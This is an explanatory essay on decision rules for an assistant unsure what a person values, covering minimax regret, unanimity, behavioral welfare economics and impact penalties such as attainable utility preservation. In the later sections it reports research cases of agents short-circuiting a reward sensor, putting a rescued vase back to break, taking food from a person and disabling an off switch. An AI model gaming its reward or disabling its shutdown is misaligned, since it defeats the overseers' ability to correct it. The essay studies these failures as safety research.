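The assistant can lower its largest regret from 8 to 7 by choosing at random. One such lottery stocks only cake with probability 1/22, both foods with probability 14/22 and nothing with probability 7/22. Its average regret is 7 under every candidate. A coin toss between stocking only cake and stocking only toast does equally well. Cake has a regret of 14 under two of the candidates and 0 under the other two, and toast has the reverse, so the average is again 7 under all four.

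Nothing can do better than 7, because of a general result about learning from unreliable evidence. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a house robot that gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. They proved that if the true reward could be anything and the signal could distort it in any way, every policy's largest possible regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

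The proof pairs each possibility with its mirror image:

1. Take any true reward function R with values between 0 and 1, and any distortion that turns it into the signal the agent sees. The set of possibilities also contains the reward function 1 − R, together with a distortion that turns it into the same signal.
2. The agent sees the same signal in both cases, so it behaves the same way. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two cases add up to t.
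3. The best policy under R is the worst under 1 − R. The agent's regrets in the two cases therefore add up to the whole gap between the best and worst policies under R.
4. At least one of the two regrets is half of that gap or more. Choosing the R with the widest gap gives the bound.

Armstrong and Mindermann's bound for an ignorant learner comes from this result. A person's behavior is a signal of what she values, but an unknown planner can distort that signal in any way, so the same proof applies.

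Alice's four candidates illustrate the bound. D3 is the mirror image of D1, and the regrets of each purchase under the two add up to 14 (6 and 8 for buying both foods, 10 and 4 for buying nothing). The same is true of D2 and D4. The greatest regret in the table is 14, so no purchase or lottery can have a maximum regret below 7, and the lottery above achieves exactly 7.

Worst-case regret is at least one half, and adding more candidate reward functions can raise it. Suppose the candidates include every way of assigning the four purchases values between 0 and 1. For any lottery, one of these reward functions gives 1 to the purchase that the lottery makes least likely and 0 to the others. That purchase has a probability of at most one quarter, so the regret is at least 0.75. With no restriction on what Alice might value, the assistant therefore minimizes worst-case regret by choosing each purchase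 with equal probability, which keeps regret to at most 0.75.

Mirror-image candidates can also make the rule do something that nobody would want. Suppose the shop sells spoiled milk, which is worth −20 under D1 and D2 and therefore 20 under D3 and D4. The assistant can now achieve the lowest possible regret, 15, by buying the milk one week in four and nothing in the other weeks. This is half of the 30 that separates cake from spoiled milk under D1. Without the milk, regret would be at least 16, because everything else for sale is worth at most 4 under D3. So the assistant would sometimes buy Alice spoiled milk in case she wants what is bad for her. Under maximin, buying nothing would still be as good as any other choice.

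Minimax regret therefore relies at least as much as maximin on the premise that excluded D3 and D4. If absurd candidates remain in the set, an agent using maximin can always fall back on doing nothing useful, while an agent using minimax regret tries to satisfy those candidates too.

Ruling out some possibilities may not be enough if the learner then averages over the rest. Everitt and colleagues also considered worlds in which only a limited number of situations could give a false reward, and good situations were common and easy to reach. Agents that averaged over the remaining possibilities could still have nearly the maximum regret, 0.99 per step out of 1 in a world of 100 situations. Such an agent settles on the situation that looks best and stays there, even if its reward is false. Choosing at random among several situations that look good can be safer when they far outnumber those with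 false rewards. As in Alice's lottery, randomness helps because the agent doesn't rely entirely on one reading of the evidence.

### Regret as a measure of what the evidence leaves open

The smallest achievable regret also measures how much the evidence leaves undecided for a particular purpose. Lazzati and Metelli built a general framework for learning rewards around this idea. For each use of a reward function, they define a loss that measures how badly a choice would turn out if a given candidate reward function were true. For planning, this loss is regret. They then make the choice with the smallest worst-case loss, and they call that worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the evidence for that use.

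The uninformativeness for the assistant's shopping is 6 if it has narrowed its candidates to D1 and D2, but 0 if it has narrowed them to D1 and D4, because cake is the best purchase under both D1 and D4. Those two disagree about whether Alice gives in to temptation and whether a shelf of both foods would be good for her, but the assistant can buy cake without settling either question.

Lazzati and Metelli point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set and act as if it were the true one. These methods don't estimate how wrong this could be. The algorithm Rob-ReL does so for one task, judging how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the smallest difference in value between the two policies, m, and the largest, M, across all reward functions in the feasible set. Its answer is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, which is off by at most (M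 − m)/2 if the true reward function is in the set.

Rob-ReL was tested on a simulated three-lane road, where a person assigned values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to passing balls, squares and triangles. The task was to estimate how much the person preferred always steering right to always steering left. The true answer was 0.39. Six pieces of feedback narrowed the possible answers to between −0.62 and 1.02, so Rob-ReL's estimate was the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. An arbitrary candidate from the range could be wrong by as much as 1.64, if it lay at one end and the true answer lay at the other.

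The midpoint halves the worst case, but the range still includes zero, so the feedback did not settle which policy the person preferred. The guarantee also depends on the feasible set. The researchers generated the feedback from the true reward function and kept it consistent with their assumptions, so the experiment did not test what happens when a person makes mistakes the learner has not allowed for.

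A midpoint can be a poor description of a person even when it limits the error. The value of cake minus the value of toast is 14 under D1 and −14 under D2. The midpoint is 0, which would mean that Alice does not care which she gets, but she does care under both candidates. Lazzati and Metelli note a similar problem in learning a whole reward function, where the function that minimizes the worst-case error may be inconsistent with the evidence.

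Regret can also help identify which missing information matters. Regan and Boutilier simulated users who answered questions about whether a particular reward was above some amount. One program asked about uncertain rewards that affected either its current policy or the alternative policy that gave it the highest regret. In problems with 10 situations and 5 actions, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. At that point, the ranges of possible rewards still had 68 percent of their original total length. A program that always asked about the widest range reduced this to 16 percent, but its regret fell more slowly.

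In a larger problem about sharing computing resources between two servers, the first program asked about only 12 percent of the rewards, compared with 68 percent when the same way of choosing questions was used with maximin policies. These methods assume truthful answers. If the assistant asks Alice which food is worth more to her, she answers "toast" under both D1 and D2, so a program that believes her will reduce its calculated regret to zero whether or not she wants toast.

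### Regret and worst-case value in language models

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares the two rules directly. It applies both to a set of reward functions close to a learned one and shows why they lead to different behavior.

Suppose a language model can give three answers to a question, with learned rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and suppose these rewards may be wrong by up to 1.5 in total. The two rules then choose as follows:

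| Rule | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Minimax regret | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 1.58 | 0.42 |

An error lowers the model's value most when it affects the answer that the model gives most often. Maximin therefore gives the first two answers equally often, even though the learned reward ranks the first higher. Under minimax regret, an error matters only to the extent that another answer would have been better. The first answer leads by 1, so the second is better only if the error exceeds 1, and a small hedge is enough.

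The paper proves that if the learned reward ranks the answers correctly but gets the gaps between them wrong, the regret rule earns at least as much true reward as the worst-case value rule. This is a good reason to prefer the regret rule when the ranking is trustworthy, but in Alice's case the ranking of cake and toast is in doubt.

The experiments used a learned reward model to train a small language model (half a billion parameters). A separate reward model, not used in training, scored the results. The two reward models agreed on which of two answers was better 85.7 percent of the time. GRPO and PPO are standard training methods that optimize the learned reward and don't account for other candidates. The table gives each method's highest score from the separate model and its learned reward at that point. Both are measured as improvements over the initial model and averaged over five runs.

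| Method | Peak held-out reward | Learned reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Regret robustness, full version | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Regret robustness, simpler version | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Worst-case value did worse than making no allowance for error and came last among all the methods tested, including several that average reward models or penalize unfamiliar answers. Regret robustness did best, but only when it spread its correction over several sampled answers and widened the candidate set as the language model moved away from its starting point. Without these two refinements, it scored slightly below PPO and GRPO. The researchers used a stronger reward model's scores to tune their method, which probably helped it.

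The advantage depended on how good the learned reward was. With a larger reward model that agreed with the separate one 95.2 percent of the time, the methods gave similar results because little error was left to guard against.

These results concern errors that a program makes when it learns from human judgments, not biases in the judgments themselves. Other researchers had trained the separate reward model on human preferences too. If people consistently favor confident answers over correct ones, both models can therefore learn the same bias, and the score will not reveal it. An equivalent test for Alice would train one model on some of her purchases and check it against another trained on the rest, and both would infer that she wants cake.

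### The cost of calculating regret

The learner can easily calculate minimax regret for a short list of candidates if it knows how the world responds to its actions and is allowed to randomize its choices. It finds the best policy for each candidate, then solves a single linear program, a standard optimization problem that computers handle well. Alice's shopping is a problem of this kind.

Feasible sets usually contain infinitely many reward functions, which makes the calculation much harder. Regan and Boutilier start with a few candidate reward functions and find the policy whose largest regret across them is smallest. They then search the whole set for a reward function under which that policy has greater regret, add it to the list, and repeat until the search finds none. The search takes the most computation because it has to choose a reward function and the best policy for it together.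 They could solve only small problems exactly, whereas maximin needed only a pair of linear programs. An approximation kept the error in minimax regret well under 10 percent on average.

Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) proved in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* that minimizing the maximum regret is NP-hard even for a finite list of possible environments, which may differ in their rewards and in how they respond to actions. No known method solves every case efficiently as the problem grows, and faster computers will not remove this difficulty entirely. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a planning problem in which a policy with no regret exists only if the puzzle has a solution. It covers policies that never choose at random.

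Engelen and colleagues showed that when the learner is unsure how the world responds to its actions, finding the best policy remains NP-hard in general even if randomized policies are allowed. Even checking that a given policy's regret stays below some limit is hard, and it remains hard when the uncertainty about each action is independent of the others, although that assumption makes a policy's worst-case value easy to calculate. The language-model method avoids these obstacles by treating each question separately and each complete answer as a single action. The worst case then has a simple formula, and the correction adds very little computation to training.

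Preparing more than one policy can reduce regret sharply if the learner will find out which candidate is true before acting. In tests by Lutz and colleagues, the largest reduction came from adding a second policy, which often brought regret close to zero. Engelen and colleagues consider a machine part with an unknown error between 0 and 1. The largest regret is 1/4 with a single setting, 1/16 with three settings to choose from, and 1/64 with five. For Alice, preparing one plan that stocks cake and another that stocks toast would be enough to remove all regret, but someone would still have to find out which plan she needs.

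## Acting only when every candidate agrees

Maximin and minimax regret both need the candidates on a common scale. The *unanimity rule* does not. The learner starts from the status quo, which is whatever will happen if it does not intervene, and makes a change only if every candidate rates the change as an improvement. It may replace the status quo s with an option x only if

J(x, R) > J(s, R) for every R in C.

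Each comparison uses only one candidate's values, so the zero and unit of those values don't affect the result. Adding a product that the assistant would never buy, such as the wedding cake, doesn't affect it either. The rule also doesn't need probabilities. Its drawback is that the assistant's purchases depend on what was on Alice's shelf when the assistant started.

### Where the assistant stops

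The table shows what Alice would gain from each change, first under D1 and then under D2.

| Starting from | To cake | To toast | To both | To nothing | Changes the rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10, −6 | −4, 8 | 4, 2 | – | Both |
| Cake | – | −14, 14 | −6, 8 | −10, 6 | None |
| Toast | 14, −14 | – | 8, −6 | 4, −8 | None |
| Both | 6, −8 | −8, 6 | – | −4, −2 | None |

With the same two readings of Alice, the outcome depends on the starting point. If the shelf is empty, the assistant stocks both foods and then stops. If Alice already has a weekly order of cake, the assistant leaves it alone, because cake is the best purchase under D1 and any change would be a loss under that reading.

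If D2 is true, this caution leaves Alice with cake, worth −6, when she could have had both foods, worth 2. Maximin with its zero at an empty shelf would select the switch. But the switch would leave her 6 worse off if D1 is true, and the unanimity rule never allows a loss under one candidate in exchange for a gain under another.

The order in which the assistant considers options can matter too. Raisin bread, worth 1 under D1 and 6 under D2, is also better than an empty shelf under both. If the assistant considers raisin bread first, it stocks it and can't later switch to both foods, since that would gain 3 under D1 but lose 4 under D2. It likewise can't switch to raisin bread if it considers both foods first.

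Once D3 is in the set, unanimity blocks every change from every starting point, because whatever is better under D1 is worse under D3. Alice keeps whatever she has, whereas maximin could move her from cake to an empty shelf if someone had set the zero at the empty shelf.

### Incomplete preferences and inertia

In *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), the economist Truman Bewley developed a rule of this kind for people who do not know the relevant probabilities. Frank Knight had distinguished *risk*, where the probabilities are known, from *uncertainty*, where they are not, and argued that entrepreneurs earn profits by taking on uncertain investments.

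Standard decision theory assumes that preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Bewley dropped this assumption. In his model, a person considers several probability distributions possible and prefers one option to another only if its expected value is higher under all of them. If each option has the higher expected value under some of the distributions, she has no preference between them. This differs from indifference, because a small bonus added to one option would make an indifferent person prefer it, but may be too small to raise its expected value above the other's under every distribution.

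Incomplete preferences don't determine a person's choice when she has no preference between the options, so Bewley added a separate *inertia* assumption that she accepts an alternative only if she prefers it to the status quo. In the version published as *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), the central problem is to make this assumption precise and defend it as rational.

Suppose an investment pays $100 if it succeeds, and an entrepreneur thinks the chance of success is somewhere between 30 and 60 percent, so its expected value is between $30 and $60. Under Bewley's theory, she buys it only for less than $30 and, if she already owns it, sells it only for more than $60. At $40 she neither buys nor sells. If she instead applied maximin to her total wealth, she would value the investment at $30 whether or not she owned it, so she would sell it for $40. Maximin ranks all her options, whereas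 Bewley's theory leaves some unranked, and in those cases she keeps what she already has.

Inertia also prevents a sequence of harmless-looking swaps from leaving Alice worse off. Without it, an assistant might replace both foods with cake and then replace cake with nothing, because D1 and D2 disagree about each change. Alice would end up with an empty shelf, which is worse than having both foods under either candidate. With inertia, every change raises her welfare under every candidate, so no sequence of changes can make her worse off.

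This is a good reason for an assistant to have some policy of leaving things as they are, but it doesn't show that the current shelf is better than the alternatives. When D1 and D2 disagree about replacing cake with both foods, they also disagree about keeping the cake. The preference for the status quo comes from the inertia assumption, and one objection to it is that doing nothing is not neutral.

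Groups face the same difficulty when their members disagree, and an assistant with several candidates for what a person values resembles a group whose members each have a veto. Disagreement within groups is one reason to study incomplete preferences. Hill (2018) also mentions that they are psychologically realistic, that there are arguments that rational people need not rank everything, and that they help explain why people stick to the status quo.

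### Frames in place of candidates

Behavioral economists faced a similar problem when judging policies for people whose choices conflict. Someone might choose an option when a form lists it first but reject it when the form lists it last. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) called features such as list order *ancillary conditions*. Others call them *frames*. A frame can affect what a person chooses but should not affect a policymaker's view of which option is better for that person. Other examples include when the choice is made, which option is labeled the default, and an arbitrary number the person has just seen.

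Their rule counts x as better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, in any frame that the policymaker accepts as evidence about the person's welfare. Suppose someone will pay at most $10 for a bottle of wine after seeing a low number and at most $30 after seeing a high one. The rule then counts buying the bottle for $5 as better than keeping the money and buying it for $40 as worse, but it does not rank buying it for $20 against keeping the money.

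This ranking can never go in a circle, however inconsistent the person is. If x were better than y, y better than z, and z better than x, she could not choose any of them when offered only those three, but she has to choose something. Bernheim and Rangel also proved that if her choices within each frame maximize some utility function, and every frame can accompany every set of options, then x is better than y exactly when its utility is higher in every frame, which is the unanimity rule with frames instead of candidates.

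Suppose Alice takes cake when it is in front of her but orders toast a week in advance. Bernheim and Rangel discuss this kind of conflict. Some people trust the advance choice because temptation has not yet set in, while others trust the choice in the moment because people may appreciate a reward properly only when it is near. Choices alone can't decide between these views, so Bernheim and Rangel would count both choices and leave cake and toast unranked.

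Their approach never produces a reading like D3, because every frame counts in favor of what the person chose in it. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* presents this as an advantage, since the criterion avoids potentially unverifiable assumptions about a person's underlying objectives and how those relate to choice. But "what she chooses is evidence of what is good for her" is itself a normative assumption, and it rules out D3. The criterion defines welfare so that nobody has to infer hidden values from behavior, which leaves the problem of inferring them unsolved.

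Green and Hojman came closer to keeping several candidates. They explained inconsistent choices as compromises between a person's conflicting preferences, and counted a change as an improvement only if all of those preferences favored it. Bernheim and Rangel object that this approach generally departs from standard welfare analysis even when a person's choices are consistent. For example, someone who always chooses cake could still be compromising between hidden preferences that disagree.

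### How much the rule leaves unranked

Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, no intervention can improve on an option that a person chose from the same menu in an admissible frame. Once the assistant counts Alice's choices in front of the shelf as admissible, it can't justify taking away her cake. Supporters may see this as respect for her choices, but it also rules out intervening when she might need help.

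The problem can get worse when a policy affects several people. An allocation of goods is *Pareto optimal* if no alternative makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. Mandler's *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics* (2014) showed that small variations in people's preferences across frames can make every allocation Pareto optimal. The criterion then gives no reason to prefer one allocation to another.

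For example, suppose one person values a pear at 1 apple and another values it at 1.05 apples. Both gain if the first sells pears to the second for, say, 1.02 apples each. Now suppose each person's valuation moves up or down by 0.1 depending on the frame. The first person is sure to gain only at a price above 1.1, and the second only at a price below 0.95, so the rule blocks the trade. It also blocks trade in the other direction.

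Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that their ranking can be very coarse when choices conflict severely, but they proved under fairly general conditions that it approaches the standard ranking as the inconsistencies become small. Their result is compatible with Mandler's. In the fruit example, trade becomes possible again if the valuations move by less than 0.025, so how small the inconsistencies need to be depends on how much the two people can gain from trading.

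A second reply is to exclude frames in which the person misunderstood the options. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Stepping out is poor evidence of what they want, because they failed to notice the danger. Their choices when they do notice the traffic are a better guide. Tests of what a person knew, or evidence about attention and memory, could justify similar exclusions in other cases.

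Removing frames can only make the ranking more complete, so the argument shifts to which ones to remove. Bernheim and Rangel reject some obvious methods:

- **Letting the person choose between her own choices.** Alice could decide in advance whether her future self should pick the food, but that is another decision made at a distance from the cake. It can't show that decisions made at a distance are better.
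- **Following the majority.** If Alice usually takes cake and rarely orders toast, the rare choice may still be the one she makes with the clearest head. The result also depends on how one counts the situations.

Evidence of confusion wouldn't help much with Alice, because she knows that the cake is cake and roughly what eating it will be like. Bernheim and Rangel argue that addiction can count as confusion, because repeated drug use disrupts the brain's system for predicting rewards when the user sees familiar cues. If researchers found the same effect in Alice when she sees cake, the assistant could disregard what she takes from the shelf and rely on what she orders in advance. But the researchers would have to know that the brain system was predicting her enjoyment badly rather than registering a real desire for cake. Temptation without a false prediction would remain in the set.

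Bernheim (2016) later argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that a framework of this kind is practical. Research on retirement saving shows how it can work and where it has problems.

### Defaults for retirement saving

Many American workers have a 401(k) plan, a retirement account to which they and often their employers contribute. Workers who take no action may contribute at a default rate, and many keep that rate. They may be avoiding the real effort of changing it, procrastinating, not paying attention, or taking the default as a hint about how much to save.

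Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2011, revised 2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, applied the Bernheim–Rangel rule to newly eligible workers at three companies that had changed their defaults. They used the number of workers who clustered at the highest rate the employer matched to infer how much workers valued contributions, and the number who stayed at the default to infer the apparent cost of opting out.

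If workers were simply weighing costs and benefits, their choices would imply that opting out was nearly free for an estimated 40 percent of them but cost the rest an average of more than $3,200, for someone earning $40,000 a year. Bernheim and colleagues doubted that a typical worker would turn down even $100 to avoid making the choice. They therefore tried models in which procrastination or inattention inflated the apparent cost, and assumed that the real cost was about $25 to $30 for a typical worker.

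For each default, they calculated upper and lower bounds, in dollars, on its value to workers across all admissible frames. The costs differed by thousands of dollars between frames, but the difference in value between one default and another was largely the same. In one model, this was because mostly workers with low apparent costs opted out, so whether those costs were real made little difference. The best default was usually the highest rate that the employer matched. With a generous match, a default of zero could cost workers 2 percent of their earnings ($800 for someone earning $40,000) or more.

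This agreement disappeared in a model where the default acts as an anchor, pulling workers' idea of the right contribution rate toward it. The model fitted the data slightly better and required an average opt-out cost of only $54, and Bernheim and colleagues considered it the most plausible explanation. But in this model the default changed how much workers seemed to want to save, so it was highly ambiguous which default was better when every frame was admitted. When they used only a neutral frame without an anchor, workers' welfare barely varied with the default. The best default was then zero, because higher contributions cost employers and the government money.

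The rule was useful when frames differed on the cost of opting out, but much less useful when they differed on how much workers wanted to save, as in the anchoring model. Alice's case is closer to the anchoring model because D1 and D2 differ on what she wants to eat.

Even disagreement about costs can matter if the employer can make workers choose for themselves. In *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, Goldin and Reck (2020) modeled a worker who acts as if leaving the default costs her γ, while her welfare falls by πγ. The share π is 1 if the whole cost is real and 0 if she never thought about opting out. Her choices can reveal γ and her preferences over contribution rates, but not π.

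Suppose an employee would gain $1,500 from switching to her ideal rate but acts as if switching costs $2,000, so she stays at the default. Making her choose improves her welfare by $1,500 if none of that cost is real, but reduces it by $500 if all of it is.

Goldin and Reck found that when π, the share of the apparent cost of leaving the default that is real, is low, the best policy is to get workers to choose actively. When π is high enough, that is the worst policy, and the best one is the default that the fewest people leave. At the firm they studied, the switch came when 8 percent of the apparent cost was real, or about $160 for the median employee, so active choice was best over only a small part of π's possible range. An employer that considers both π = 0 and π = 1 possible, and changes policy only when every candidate value favors the change, will keep whichever of the two policies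 it has.

If workers also save too little when they choose actively, the best policy shifts toward a high default. *Rationalizations and mistakes* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) applied the same reasoning to people who stay in a health plan or don't claim social benefits, where the apparent costs of switching or claiming may again be real or mistaken.

### Assistants that let people decline to compare

An AI assistant can also cause trouble by forcing a person to rank options she can't compare. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers an assistant that has thought of an alternative to the status quo and can carry it out, do nothing, or let the person decide. The person may have several utility functions at once, such as one for cost and one for comfort, and none of them is a mistake.

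Suppose D1 and D2 each describe part of what Alice wants. Replacing both foods with cake gains 6 on D1 and loses 8 on D2, so she chooses cake only if she gives D1 more than 4/7 of the weight. If the weight she uses varies around one half, she will usually choose both foods and sometimes cake. She will always choose both foods over an empty shelf, because having the foods is better on both measures.

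Benavoli and colleagues showed that such a person appears to make random mistakes when an assistant assumes she has a single utility function. The apparent noise is proportional to the gap between her gains on the two measures. For Alice, this gap is 14 when she compares cake with both foods, but only 2 when she compares both foods with nothing. She therefore seems most careless when her values conflict.

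This matters because an assistant that is certain of her utility function and thinks she makes mistakes always expects to do better by following its own estimate than by letting her decide. Benavoli and colleagues point out that companies usually train language models on judgments in which people must pick one of two answers, even if neither seems better overall.

They propose letting people say that options are incomparable and learning several utility functions from their choices. In a simulated example, a program recovered two utility functions from 100 choices in which the person could select more than one option. They proved that if the person makes no mistakes, letting her decide is never worse on every measure than acting or doing nothing. She keeps the status quo unless a change is better for her on the measures she cares about. When the assistant can't rank its own options, it takes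 no action.

However, a conflict within a person's values is different from uncertainty about what those values are. If Alice really has both sets of values, no further evidence will make cake and toast comparable. If only one of D1 and D2 is true, she has a preference that the assistant doesn't know. Benavoli and colleagues' guarantee also holds only if she makes no mistakes. If she makes mistakes and the assistant is unsure what she wants, whether it should let her decide depends on the case.

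## Preserving the ability to serve other values later

An assistant that can't tell which interpretation of Alice's values is correct can at least avoid making any of them impossible to act on. If it buys the wrong food this week, it can buy the right food next week, but if it throws away her toaster and she turns out to want toast, it can no longer make her any.

*Option value* is the value of keeping actions available until the assistant knows more about what the person wants. Suppose D1 and D2 are equally likely. If the assistant has to commit now, its best choice on average is to stock both foods, which is worth 3. If it learns which reading is true before it shops, it can buy cake under D1 or toast under D2, for an average of 9. Keeping both purchases possible until then is worth the difference, 6.

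Under maximin, opposite candidates left no useful action, but here they don't cancel out. The table shows the value of the best remaining purchase under each candidate when some purchases are no longer possible.

| Still available | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four purchases | 10 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Cake or nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Toast or nothing | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

Losing toast reduces the best available reward by 8 under D2 and by 4 under D3, and doesn't increase it under any candidate. Adding an option to a list can't make the best option worse under any reward function. The assistant therefore has a reason to protect the toaster even before anyone has ruled out D3 and D4, provided that somebody will later pick the best option.

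### The penalty, step by step

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, developed this idea into a method called *attainable utility preservation* (AUP). They had in mind designers who give an agent a flawed reward function, notice its mistakes and correct it. The correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed something that the right reward function depends on. AUP works as follows:

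1. The designers choose some auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, in addition to the task reward R. These can be random and need not include the right one.
2. For each auxiliary function, the agent estimates Qᵢ(s, a), the most it could earn on Rᵢ from now on if it took action a in situation s. This is its *attainable utility*.
3. It compares each action with doing nothing, written ∅, and adds up the changes: Penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.
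4. It divides the penalty by a scale, such as the total attainable utility after doing nothing, multiplies the result by a weight λ, and subtracts this from the task reward.

Suppose Alice asks the assistant to clear the kitchen counter, where her toaster stands. Putting the toaster in a cupboard earns a reward of 0.8. Throwing it away earns 1, because that also saves cupboard space. One auxiliary function gives 1 for each day the assistant makes toast, and another gives 1 for each day it makes cake. Ten days remain after today.

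| Action | Task reward | Attainable toast | Attainable cake | Penalty ÷ scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Cupboard | 0.8 | 9 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Throw away | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 |

Putting the toaster in the cupboard loses one day of toast, because the assistant needs a turn to take it out again. With λ at 0.1, the assistant throws the toaster away, which scores 0.95, while the cupboard scores 0.795. With λ at 1, it uses the cupboard, which scores 0.75, while throwing the toaster away scores 0.5. With λ at 20, both actions score below zero, so it leaves the counter as it is.

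Neither auxiliary function has to describe what Alice values. If she wants toasted crumpets, the toast function still protects the toaster. Turner and colleagues expected such overlaps to be common, since breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves it. On AXRP (2021), an AI safety podcast, Turner described the aim as an agent that could do well without knowing the true human goal it should eventually pursue.

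### Reachable states, losses and gains

*Relative reachability*, an earlier method, protects access to states of the world instead of the ability to earn rewards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, calculate how much harder each possible state is to reach than it would have been by default, and average the losses. If the toaster can be on the counter, in the cupboard or gone, throwing it away puts two of the three states out of reach, for a penalty of 2/3. Putting it in the cupboard incurs no penalty if delays don't count.

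This improves on only checking whether the agent can return to where it started. That test gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so an agent that has to do one irreversible thing has no reason to avoid others.

Relative reachability is close to a special case of AUP with one auxiliary reward function for each state, but it penalizes only losses, whereas AUP also penalizes gains. Turner and colleagues penalize gains, even though nobody minds if an agent becomes better able to serve the right values, because otherwise the agent could disable its off switch without penalty. An agent that is about to be shut down can get no reward afterwards, so disabling the switch raises its attainable utility on almost every reward function.

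Penalizing gains, however, can discourage the assistant from saving an option that would otherwise disappear, even though the method is meant to preserve options. Suppose Alice's bread is about to go moldy, and the assistant could freeze it. Freezing the bread would let the assistant make toast on all ten of the next ten days instead of only two. The penalty for freezing it is 8 divided by the scale of 12, or 0.67, which is more than the penalty for throwing away the toaster. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalizes only negative effects, which avoids this but brings back the problem with the off switch.

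### Three baselines and their failures

All these penalties need a baseline to measure change against. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, a baseline of this kind measures an agent's impact and not how well it performs, so it has a different job from the zero point in worst-case planning. Researchers have tried three:

- **The starting state.** The agent compares the world with how it was at the beginning. But the world also changes by itself, and the agent may try to stop it. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, it took a dish off a sushi conveyor belt before a hungry person could eat it.
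- **Inaction.** The agent compares the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase kept incurring a penalty. The agent collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*.
- **Stepwise inaction.** The agent compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. This removes the reason for offsetting but can miss delayed effects. When an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, breaking is the default. To catch such effects, the agent has to simulate what would follow each choice.

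Simulation doesn't catch every side effect. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open a door to leave for the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise penalty counts the broken vase against the agent when it opens the door, even if it closes the door afterward. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The 2018 paper describes a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. The agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the spill is compared with a crash.

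Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing with a world in which the agent never acted, which would lead the agent to close the door. But the same comparison led an agent to put a vase back on the belt. In both cases the agent restores what would have happened without it, and the only difference is that people want the door closed but don't want the vase put back. So the choice of baseline can depend on what people value, which the agent doesn't know.

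### Results in small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task, and causing a particular side effect took 2 points off a score it couldn't see. AUP used 30 random auxiliary reward functions. The table shows which methods got the best possible outcome in each test.

| Method | Keep a crate out of a corner | Avoid bumping into a person | Leave the off switch alone | Rescue a vase for good | Let a pallet reach a person |
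|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Relative reachability used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and, like AUP, also penalized gains. The table is therefore better evidence about these two choices than about whether to protect states or rewards.

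Five random auxiliary functions were enough to keep the agent from pushing the crate into the corner, although nobody had told it to avoid doing so. This supports the idea that the ability to achieve one goal correlates with the ability to achieve others. The results also depended on the weight λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished a task that ended when it reached the goal, because ending the task eliminated all the reward it could still have earned. A simpler version of AUP that didn't simulate delayed effects disabled the off switch.

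Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method rewards an agent for remaining able to complete random future tasks, but only those that would have been possible by default. They proved that in a world without chance events, this reward never gives the agent a reason to interfere. Without the restriction, their agent took sushi away from a person. An exact version of the method caused no side effects but ran out of memory in the largest world. In that world, a neural network approximation caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three when the agent had no such reward.

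### Results in a larger world

SafeLife is a set of tasks based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many neighbors are alive, so a small disturbance can spread. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used SafeLife to test AUP with a single auxiliary reward function. They made this function by training a network to compress what the agent saw during random exploration into one number. They measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells, which the task reward ignored. The table compares AUP with the same training method without a penalty.

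| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
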